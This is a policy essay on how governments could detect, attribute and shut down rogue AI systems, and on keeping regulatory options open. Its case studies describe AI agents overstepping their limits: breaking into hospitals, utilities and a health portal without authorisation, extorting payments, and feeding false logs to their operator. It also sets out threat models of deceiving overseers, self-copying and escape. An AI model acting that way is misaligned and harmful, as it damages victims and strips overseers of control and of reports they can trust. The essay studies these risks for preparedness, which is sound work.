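Export controls, safety laws and better testing can make a serious AI incident less likely, but they don't determine who would notice one, who would be responsible for the system involved, what the government could lawfully order, or who could carry out the order within hours. Without these answers, a government with good preventive rules may still lack any response capability, meaning a specific action it can take in a crisis.

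Even very reliable prevention lets some incidents through. Suppose safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous failures, and AI systems have 100 chances to fail each year. The chance of at least one failure getting through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies and governments still concentrate on prevention, partly because a company that prepares for a crisis pays the whole cost while everyone benefits a little, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others. Mengesha argues that extra effort would now do more good if it went to response, but doesn't want less prevention.

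### One system on rented servers

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that tests each of these questions. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the AI agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

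A government can't respond to a rogue AI system until someone notices it. Each victim would probably see a single intrusion, with no reason to connect it to the others, while the operator of the data centre running the system would see an ordinary paying customer. Officials who suspected a rogue system would struggle to find it. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so many more sites could host it, and they are smaller and less visible than the ones that train frontier models. The training thresholds in AI laws wouldn't help with this search.

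Officials then need someone they can order to act. The developer made the original model but has no control over the adapted version or the servers. The firm rents the servers but has lost control of the agent. The data centre's operator can switch off the machines, but it has a contract with the firm and may not know what the machines are running.

The government may also lack the legal power to act quickly. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to such a system. If the companies refused to act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time.

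Even a valid order might not work. The report sets out six steps, from the least drastic to the most:

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it or cancel its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' hardware |
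| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or doesn't answer |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the servers on, or the system moves abroad |

In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A capable AI system could also cause several of these failures at once, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

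Legal obstacles would matter less in a much worse emergency, when officials might act first and deal with lawsuits later. Cutting the power would not stop an agent that could copy itself to new servers faster than people could find the old ones. The authority to order a quick shutdown is therefore most valuable in intermediate cases, where a system is dangerous enough to justify the order but slow enough to catch. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals neglect this, because the proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and include little about how to stop it.

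### Two tests of detection and notification

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026) reports Hugging Face's timeline, in which the agents took about 17,600 actions without human involvement over four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and used AI to reconstruct the agents' actions in hours instead of days, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). It took longer to work out whose agents they were. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Agents still working at the same pace could have taken another 15,600 actions in those four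 days.

The second incident went much worse for the victim. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency behind the country's Medicare health insurance. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to date each step. In Australian time, the delays were:

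| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Email until the agency's staff saw it | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
| Staff seeing the email until the portal went offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

Other reports date the breach to 18 June, which gives the 84 days before notification reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

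OpenAI's delays account for 83 of the 88 days between the breach and the shutdown of the portal. The company took 54 days to find the incident, which it discovered in a review of billions of test and training runs. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts".

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had learned it was better to inform victims even when it has only partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's review will examine why its systems missed the intrusion.

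The government's share of the delay was shorter, but still long. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox for security tips, which attracts hoaxes and was checked by staff once a day. An agent working at the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion could have taken about 5,800 actions before anyone at Services Australia read the message. Both sides could easily fix this by agreeing in advance on a contact who answers at any hour.

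Services Australia also treated the breach as an ordinary cyber incident. It rated the impact "low", apparently because the agent hadn't reached personal data, and told Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. When a ministerial adviser asked that day whether the institute was involved, the agency's security chief replied that his team had focused on verification and repair.

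That order of work made sense for a leaking database. But with an AI agent, officials also need to know whether it is still running, whether its developer can control it, and whether it has done the same thing elsewhere. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cyber incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares reporting deadlines elsewhere. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will require reports of safety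 incidents within 72 hours.

Under a five-day reporting deadline starting when OpenAI recorded the breach, the Australian government would have known by 17 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did. But a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and the first 54 days were the longest part of the delay. Many deadlines also apply only to serious incidents, and Services Australia didn't consider this one serious even after confirming it.

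These two cases provide little evidence about whether a government could stop an AI system that nobody controls. The agents belonged to a company that cooperated once it understood what had happened, and neither government had to force a shutdown.

### What RAND learned from simulated crises

RAND has tried to study the harder cases with its "Day After AGI" exercises. By October 2025 it had run them 52 times, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven in RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of advanced AI.

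Each exercise lasts two hours and usually has 10 to 16 players. In the main format, they play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator leads their discussion of what to recommend. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they reconsider. RAND's analysts go through the notes for the judgments the players found hardest and the capabilities and ready-made plans they wished they had.

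*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a game scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' recommendations depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both at once, so every group wanted a faster way to trace an attack to its source. In all four runs, players also wanted a channel to Beijing set up before the crisis.

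Players suggested measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and having plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown, because they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to reach the companies that ran them, many of which might be foreign. One group pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to organise a response.

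*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of another scenario, Two Moonshots. In it, China starts a $200 billion programme to build advanced AI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it already. Players again struggled to judge whether the technical claims were true. Those who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted to act faster, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

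The exercises are good at revealing questions that officials can't answer. They can't show how likely a crisis is, because the designers decide in advance that one will happen. In Robot Insurgency, the designers also tell the players after a week who was responsible, whereas a real government might wait much longer to find out or never be certain.

Players wanted these capabilities, but that isn't evidence that the capabilities would work. Nobody had to pay for them, find the legal authority or switch off a real machine. RAND plans to run what would be a more useful test, giving some future groups the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution, to see whether those groups do better.

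The players also only partly resembled the people who would attend a real crisis meeting. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former government officials. Officials in a real emergency would have larger staffs and secret intelligence, but they would also face rivalries between departments and the fear of being blamed, which are hard to reproduce in two hours.

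### Three kinds of plan

American proposals for AI emergencies have focused on getting information to the right officials. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the federal government would handle an AI that escapes control, a foreign power that steals a model, and a public model that helps someone build a biological weapon. They noted that the National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI risk.

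The study's ten recommendations include regular interviews with developers' employees, inspectors inside the companies, a hotline with trained staff, a dedicated emergency unit, regular drills and written triggers for each plan. The study also recommends that the government settle which agency is responsible for what. The hotline and the division of responsibilities address the problems Australia had in September 2026, when a warning sat unread and the AI specialists heard about it last. However, the study's argument relies on scenarios that assume AI research could speed up sharply and developers might be unable to control their systems' goals.

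Plans for loss of control start later, once an AI is operating outside anyone's control. RAND and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published such plans in 2025. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on them and divides the response into containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and neutralization, which removes it. Officials should keep containment in place until neutralization is complete, because a hidden copy could otherwise restart.

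How to contain a system depends on why people lost control of it. If many AI systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise, an automatic circuit breaker can stop them and then reset, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices plunge. If a system is resisting control, Gruetzemacher prefers a planned series of increasingly strong measures that officials authorize one by one. The mildest are monitoring the system more closely and isolating particular machines. Stronger ones cut off networks and data centres, and the most extreme shut down power supplies, despite the catastrophic harm that would cause.

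Officials may have to choose a response before they know which kind of emergency they face, so players in RAND's exercises wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, although they took up most of the time in the Medicare case.

China has gone furthest in fitting AI into an existing emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into four phases, which authorities already use for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues suggest what each could involve for AI:

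1. Prevention and preparedness: companies agree on safety measures in advance and set up channels to the authorities.
2. Monitoring and early warning: developers test models regularly, and computing providers look for signs of a system copying itself.
3. Response and rescue: companies restrict or suspend a dangerous model and report the incident.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: investigators find out what went wrong, and everyone practises for the next time.

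In February 2025 the Chinese government's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Officials therefore don't have to invent a procedure or argue about the kind of emergency during an incident.

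It is much less clear how well the system would work in a severe AI emergency. Zhang and colleagues say that China's AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its measures for reducing catastrophic risk remain underdeveloped. Their own proposals focus on prevention, and they compare them to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. Their best example of a quick response is from early 2026, when regulators restricted OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. But telling state organisations to stop using a product is far easier than finding and stopping an AI system that is evading detection.

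China's advantage over the United States is a standard procedure with assigned roles. To bring countries without one closer to this, Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies file their plans for specific scenarios. An official could then discover before a crisis that, say, a cloud company plans to wait for a developer's permission while the developer plans to wait for the government. Companies may resist, since a published plan limits their freedom to decide later. Detailed plans could also help an attacker, but the proposal allows access to be restricted to the relevant organisations and the authority that runs the registry.

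### Emergency powers, abuse and false alarms

Politicians in several countries responded to the incidents of 2026 by proposing a "kill switch", a legal power to shut down a dangerous AI system. Two members of the US Congress introduced a bill in July (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). In November, California's recommendations on AI safety called for a power to order immediate shutdowns, and three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act that would let the federal government stop models posing "serious and immediate danger". Neither November proposal had become law when Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reviewed them on 23 November.

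In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to add an emergency shutdown power. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a common reaction that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology.

The government rejected the call for a "kill switch" in September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). A national shutdown power would therefore have limited reach, but it could still help if a rogue system were running in a British data centre. Clement-Jones says the government currently has no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown.

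Emergency powers can also be dangerous. A government could use them to punish a company it dislikes or shut down a service its opponents use, and claim it was acting for safety. Even now, officials apparently don't always rely on technical evidence, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models. In two of RAND's runs, players worried that building shutdown switches into large numbers of connected products could affect civil rights.

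A bill that creates an emergency power can also serve other aims. For example, an Australian private member's bill would require shutdown mechanisms in certain advanced AI systems and halt construction of new AI data centres until Parliament ended the ban, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026).

False alarms could be more common than abuse. Suppose officials review 1,000 alerts a year and one is a real emergency. If their test catches 95 percent of real emergencies and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other alerts, it will produce about 20 false alarms for each real one. If officials shut down a data centre after every alarm, they would repeatedly cut off its other customers, which might include hospitals, and would soon stop trusting the test. An attacker could also fake an emergency to provoke a damaging shutdown.

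Most of the proposed safeguards limit either who can use the power or how much harm a mistake can do. Bureau of AI, a website on AI risk management, points out that the terms "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" don't define what evidence is enough. It recommends that organisations write down observable triggers, such as a model acting outside its test environment, name the person who decides and a deputy, and keep records that an outsider can check. It also recommends practising shutdowns to find out how long they take and what else stops working. Reviewers need to be able to choose what they examine, since a company could otherwise show them only favourable evidence.

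Triggers can be too rigid as well as too vague. A precise list made in 2025 might have missed the way agents behaved in 2026, while a broad one gives officials more room for abuse. One way to manage this is to require less evidence for measures that are easy to undo. Officials could isolate one machine for a few hours on reasonable suspicion, but to shut down a whole data centre they would need much stronger evidence and, where time allows, a judge's approval.

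Gruetzemacher suggests reducing the harm from the shutdown itself, with backup power and more secure supplies of food and medicine. Officials who know that a shutdown will do limited damage are more likely to order one when they should, and a false alarm does less harm. Backup power would have to go to places like hospitals and not to data centres, where generators can keep a rogue system running.

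## Could a government lose the ability to change course later?

Officials can reverse some mistakes quickly, for example by restarting a data centre that they shut down after a false alarm. Other mistakes are permanent, including some that do almost no harm at first. If a government does nothing while chips spread or a company trains a dangerous model, it may be unable to choose a stricter policy later.

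### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, when one knows more. An irreversible choice destroys it, so a government should count that loss as a disadvantage of the choice.

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights (trained parameters) of a new model. If the model is harmless, publishing it brings 100 units of benefit. If it is dangerous, publishing it does 400 units of harm. Officials think there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. A year of testing would settle the question, but would use up 20 units of the benefit. With these invented figures, the expected results are:

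| Choice | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 | 50 |
| Test for a year, then publish only if harmless | 0.9 × 80 | 72 |
| Wait a year without testing, then publish | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 400 | 32 |
| Publish now, if the company could withdraw the model after 20 units of harm | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 | 88 |

Publishing now has a positive expected result, but testing first is worth 22 units more. Waiting without testing is the worst choice, because the delay lowers the expected result and the government learns nothing. If the company could withdraw the model, publishing at once would be best. Waiting is therefore valuable when a choice is hard to undo and the government will use the time to learn.

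### Fifteen ways to lose the power to restrain AI

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could stop governments from restraining AI development if they later decided that they had to. He assumes a particular system of restraint, in which governments:

- ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute
- move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres
- check that nobody uses those chips for banned training
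- track new chips from the factory onwards
- restrict research that would make the compute limit useless
- let other countries verify all of this

People could keep using existing models, provided these weren't catastrophically dangerous. Barnett's definition of that phrase covers models that could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either.

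The system focuses on training because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Barnett points out that governments would need most of this system to slow AI development or steer it towards safer methods. They would need much less of it if they relied mainly on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports.

He then lists 15 pathways by which governments could lose this option, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

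| Group | Pathway | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments can't track existing chips | Difficult |
| | Governments can't track new chip production | Difficult |
| | Users defeat the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Training limits | Developers can train one model across many small sites | Difficult |
| | Algorithms keep becoming more efficient | Almost impossible |
| | New methods need far less training compute | Almost impossible |
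| | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one | Almost impossible |
| | Someone releases or steals its weights | Almost impossible |
| | A model that can survive without human help gets loose | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
| | AI companies gain too much influence | Reversible |
| | Countries refuse international inspections | Reversible |
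| | Countries won't punish violations | Reversible |
| | Power spreads to more countries, or a war starts | Difficult |

Five of the pathways are almost impossible to reverse because they involve knowledge or software, which people can copy and can't be made to forget. Six are difficult to reverse, and four are reversible. Most of the reversible ones depend on decisions that governments could change. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

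The pathways also make one another worse. One chain in Barnett's analysis starts with untracked chips and ends with a model that nobody can control:

1. Smugglers and small buyers acquire chips that no government can find. On their own, these chips are in groups too small to train a frontier model.
2. Developers improve distributed training, which splits one training run among many sites. If a run needs 10,000 chips and governments monitor only sites with more than 500, a developer could use 20 sites of 500. Both leading companies and smaller groups are publishing ways to reduce the data exchange that makes this difficult now.
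3. A developer uses this method to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments discover it and order the developer to delete it. But training leaves copies on many chips and saves earlier versions along the way, so the developer can't prove that every copy is gone.
4. Someone leaks or publishes the weights, or the model copies itself to other servers. It needs so few chips that people can run it on machines that governments don't monitor.

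The chain can also reinforce itself. If the new model can do AI research, restricting human researchers will achieve much less. Research then produces better distributed training and more efficient algorithms, which make the next dangerous model easier to train.

In Barnett's table, eight of the 14 pathways other than distributed training can also lead directly to the third step, in which someone trains a dangerous model. A government that stopped all smuggling would still have to deal with the other pathways, including a company that trains the model openly in a registered data centre.

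Barnett doesn't think officials will be able to see when they are about to lose control. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act early. His recommendations include requiring new chips to report their location constantly, encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and stopping chipmaking equipment from spreading to countries that might refuse inspections. He also recommends mandatory reports from AI companies, research on ways to monitor chips, and talks between the United States and China.

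Barnett's reversibility ratings are his own judgments, and he gives no method for reproducing them. Some are easy to dispute. For example, he rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, but he also expects the companies to grow richer and use AI to sway public opinion. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

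His analysis also covers only one kind of lost option. A government that halts AI development may be unable to resume it on good terms, because researchers move away, companies close and a rival that cheated gains the lead. Someone worried mainly about those losses could draw up an equally long table of ways restraint is hard to undo.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Releasing model weights is the clearest case of an irreversible choice. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can withdraw the model, block a customer or add a safeguard. If it shares the weights with a few partners, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, although Barnett says verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, there is no practical way to get them back.

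Copying a model is fast because the files are small. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in a little over two hours, so a government that learned of a dangerous release the next morning would probably be too late to prevent copying.

An open-weight release can still be a good decision. Most models aren't catastrophically dangerous, and publishing them lets outsiders study them and small companies build on them. The harm from a release can also shrink over time even though the copies remain, for example when software companies fix the vulnerabilities the model could find.

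Withholding a model also gives less protection if Chinese developers publish a similar one six to nine months later. The delay would still be useful if hospitals and software companies used those months to strengthen their defences. A government that wanted to prevent the release of such models altogether would need other countries to agree.

### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Winter and Bullock agree with Barnett that governments should act before they are certain, but they would preserve something different. Their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy rules for now while quickly building the government's ability to write and enforce good ones. In the Institute for Law & AI's announcement of the essay in April 2026, Winter and Bullock give four assumptions behind it:

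1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and that companies will develop it within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and dangers they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

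A preview page for the essay includes a fifth assumption, that the technology's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially if governments adopt sensible measures. Winter and Bullock need something like this assumption to argue against strict rules now, but not to argue for more testers and better information, which optimists and pessimists could both want. The final essay relies instead on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually, though not always, benefited society in the long run.

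Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give the government more information. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones privately to a federal agency. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Independent auditors would check whether companies had good safety plans and were following them. Like Egan and colleagues, Winter and Bullock also want more protection for whistleblowers. California's 2025 law protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage those risks.

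They also want governments to test models, share the results with allies, and set voluntary security standards to protect model weights from theft. Companies would be able to share safety information with one another without breaking competition law.

Other measures make rules easier to change. A legislature could pass a rule that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous skill. It could also let an agency define which models a law covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of an earlier model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency with the power to set the threshold could have lowered it without waiting for the legislature to pass a new law.

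A government that isn't ready may also regulate more harshly when it finally acts. Officials who discover a danger suddenly, with little information and no specialists, are more likely to choose a crude ban. Winter and Bullock therefore think AI companies should support these preparations too.

### Keeping several strategies available

The third proposal covers national strategy as a whole. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (September 2026) recommended what it calls "Freedom of Action". It compares seven archetypal strategies. Matt Chessen, who presented the work for RAND in December, said that each rests on unresolved assumptions and "carries a pathology". The United States could lose options by committing to one of them too early or by waiting too long.

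The most detailed public summary is by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a large stake in American AI policy. According to his summary, the best strategy depends on five uncertainties: how soon AI will become too dangerous to be worth its benefits, whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether a government can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad. The weaknesses in this table are inferences from those uncertainties and are not RAND's own wording:

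| Strategy | What the United States would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes | A decisive lead may be impossible |
| Co-Development | Build advanced AI with a group of countries that includes China, sharing compute and control | Rivals may refuse to cooperate or accept monitoring |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, gradual deployment, independent tests and the ability to recover from incidents | Danger may arrive before society can adapt |
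| Moratorium | Seek a global halt above set thresholds, with verification | Countries may not agree or may cheat |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier development and prevent, or if necessary destroy, foreign programmes | It may be impossible to find and suppress them |
| Continuity of Society | Build protected, self-sufficient settlements after everything else has failed | Most people may be beyond help |
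| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe | The first serious failure may be too large to learn from |

Under Freedom of Action, the government would prepare for several of these at once. Clark's summary groups the preparations into four programmes. The first funds AI safety, spreads the benefits of AI and prepares society for disruption. The second builds tools to monitor frontier models and compute, verify agreements and regulate the technology. The third reforms the military and intelligence agencies. The fourth helps citizens, companies and officials respond, partly through emergency plans.

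Clark thinks that current American policy is closest to Acceleration, and compares it to building a faster car without adding seatbelts or brakes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, also emphasizes options. It proposes trying to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI while giving leaders as many long-term options as possible, rather than racing for the technology or slowing it down.

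### How keeping options open can fail

A government can use option value as an excuse for delay. There will always be more to learn about AI next year, so an official who dislikes a rule can keep recommending another study. Delay may also suit AI companies, a concern Bullock discussed on the Future of Life Institute podcast *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. If a company trains a dangerous model during the delay, the government has in effect chosen to allow it.

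Rules that take effect only after a specified event could limit this problem, because officials would have to say in advance what would change their minds. But if Barnett is right that nobody can see the point of no return, a rule that requires clear evidence of danger may take effect too late. A fixed date for reconsidering the policy would help, since it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a warning sign, but it would have to come while the government still had a choice.

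Another danger is that a later government may misuse new powers. Winter and Bullock admit that giving agencies control over such an important technology can raise constitutional problems and weaken democratic accountability. They would limit what agencies can decide and make them answer to Congress and the White House. These safeguards protect the public less when the White House is misusing the powers, and the ban on publishing CAISI's assessments shows how easily political leaders can restrict a technical agency. Barnett's measures need safeguards too. A system that constantly reports where every chip is could help enforce a treaty, but it could also help a government find and shut down its critics' computers.

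People also disagree about how much governments should spend to keep their options open. Winter and Bullock say that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on the measures they recommend. They argue that the stakes would justify the spending even if there were a 95 percent chance of the money being wasted. For example, a $1 billion programme with a 5 percent chance of working has an expected benefit greater than its cost if success is worth more than $20 billion, which is small compared with the value of another industrial revolution.

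Almost any programme passes this argument's test, so the argument doesn't help a government decide whether to spend its next billion on testers or on verification technology. There may not be enough qualified people for both. Political capital is also limited, and a president who has just persuaded Congress to fund a testing agency may struggle to win support for a treaty.

Barnett says his measures would cost relatively little now. That is plausible for reporting and for research on monitoring. It is less plausible for restrictions on chip sales to small buyers or on exports of chipmaking equipment, which would cost companies revenue and annoy friendly countries.

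Choosing some options can also rule out others. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) compares two plans for preventing an AI disaster. The first is a global pause, which needs public support, informed politicians and technology to verify a treaty. The second is a backup in case a pause proves impossible, in which careful companies gain a lead over careless ones and use it to make their systems safe. Alexander prefers the pause but thinks some campaigners are giving up the backup for little or no gain. For example, if the careful companies stop on their own, the careless ones take the lead and the second plan becomes impossible.

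National strategies conflict in the same way. The United States would find it hard to prepare for both Dominance and Co-Development, because efforts to suppress China's AI programme would give China a reason to refuse inspections. Even people who want to delay advanced AI disagree about which options to give up. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, countries make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Barnett would instead restrict research that makes AI more capable, and worries that more participants would make an agreement harder.

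A government that threatens to restrict something later can also lose the option to do so. Barnett warns that governments expecting a global ban might stockpile chips in secret. A country that spent years openly preparing for such a ban would give its rivals time to stockpile.

### Disagreement about what to preserve

Barnett, Winter and Bullock, and RAND all want governments to know more about frontier models and to have experts who can act on that information, but their other goals differ. Barnett wants governments to keep the physical ability to stop dangerous training anywhere in the world. Winter and Bullock want democratic governments to be able to make good decisions without slowing innovation, and they consider a treaty banning frontier development a bad policy. RAND's strategy aims to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives and keeps control over its own future.

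RAND's two aims could conflict, because an agreement that made everyone safer might require the United States to give up part of its lead. Keeping options open only postpones the choice between those aims. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* describes this problem using the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel. National leaders have reasons that apply to everyone, such as preventing suffering, and reasons that come from their duty to their own country. Nagel thought that both were legitimate and that reasoning couldn't remove the tension between them.

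These approaches lead to different decisions when a company is about to train a model that could do AI research without human help. Barnett favors stopping at this point, because nobody could later prove that the company had deleted the model. Under Winter and Bullock's approach, the company would report its plans, protect the weights and let the government test the model, and the rules would become stricter if the danger became clear. RAND's strategy would base the decision partly on whether the model was likely to give the United States a lasting lead, and whether other countries would stop if the United States did.

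A government can hire testers and require reports before it settles this disagreement, but it can't postpone a decision about the training run. If officials wait for more evidence, the company will train the model and Barnett's option will no longer be available.

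## Is the greater danger losing a race or running one?

If a government stops a dangerous training run and its rival carries on, how much the government loses depends on what the rival could do with a lead. Some people think the worst mistake the United States could make is to let China build advanced AI first. Others think it is to race for it, because a race makes accidents and war more likely whoever wins.

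### The case for staying ahead

The US government officially holds that it is in a race it has to win. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan compares AI with the space race and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It aims to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supplies, and spread American technology among allies while denying it to rivals.

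The case for racing is strongest if AI gives a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain from arriving first. Suppose China is eight months behind when American AI doubles the speed of American AI research. In the eight months China needs to reach the same point, American developers make progress that would previously have taken sixteen months. China is still eight months behind in time, but the gap in capability has doubled. If later models speed up research again, the gap keeps growing.

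A large enough lead in AI could have military uses. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) gives the examples of a missile defence that cancels a rival's nuclear deterrent and a cyber weapon that completely disrupts its infrastructure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that whoever leads "will have a decisive military advantage". If he is right and an authoritarian government takes the lead, other countries may never catch up.

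Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead makes AI safer, because it gives democratic countries a margin for error during a dangerous period. A country can spend six months testing a model and still finish first if it is eight months ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. Anthropic's revised safety policy gives this some support, since the company no longer pledges to pause when it lacks a significant lead.

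But a lead only improves safety if someone uses the extra time for safety work. Several American companies are close behind one another, so none of them can use the country's eight-month lead to slow down without falling behind the others. The government would have to slow all of them, or they would have to agree to slow down together.

### How a race could cause the disaster

Frelinger and Mueller's *AGI Rideout* (April 2026) starts from the belief that the first country to build advanced AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They argue that an all-out race driven by this belief is itself a serious risk to American security. In a RAND podcast (2026), they compare the race to taking a boat through unmapped rapids. The government can't see far ahead and has little control over the current, so much of its job is to keep the boat upright.

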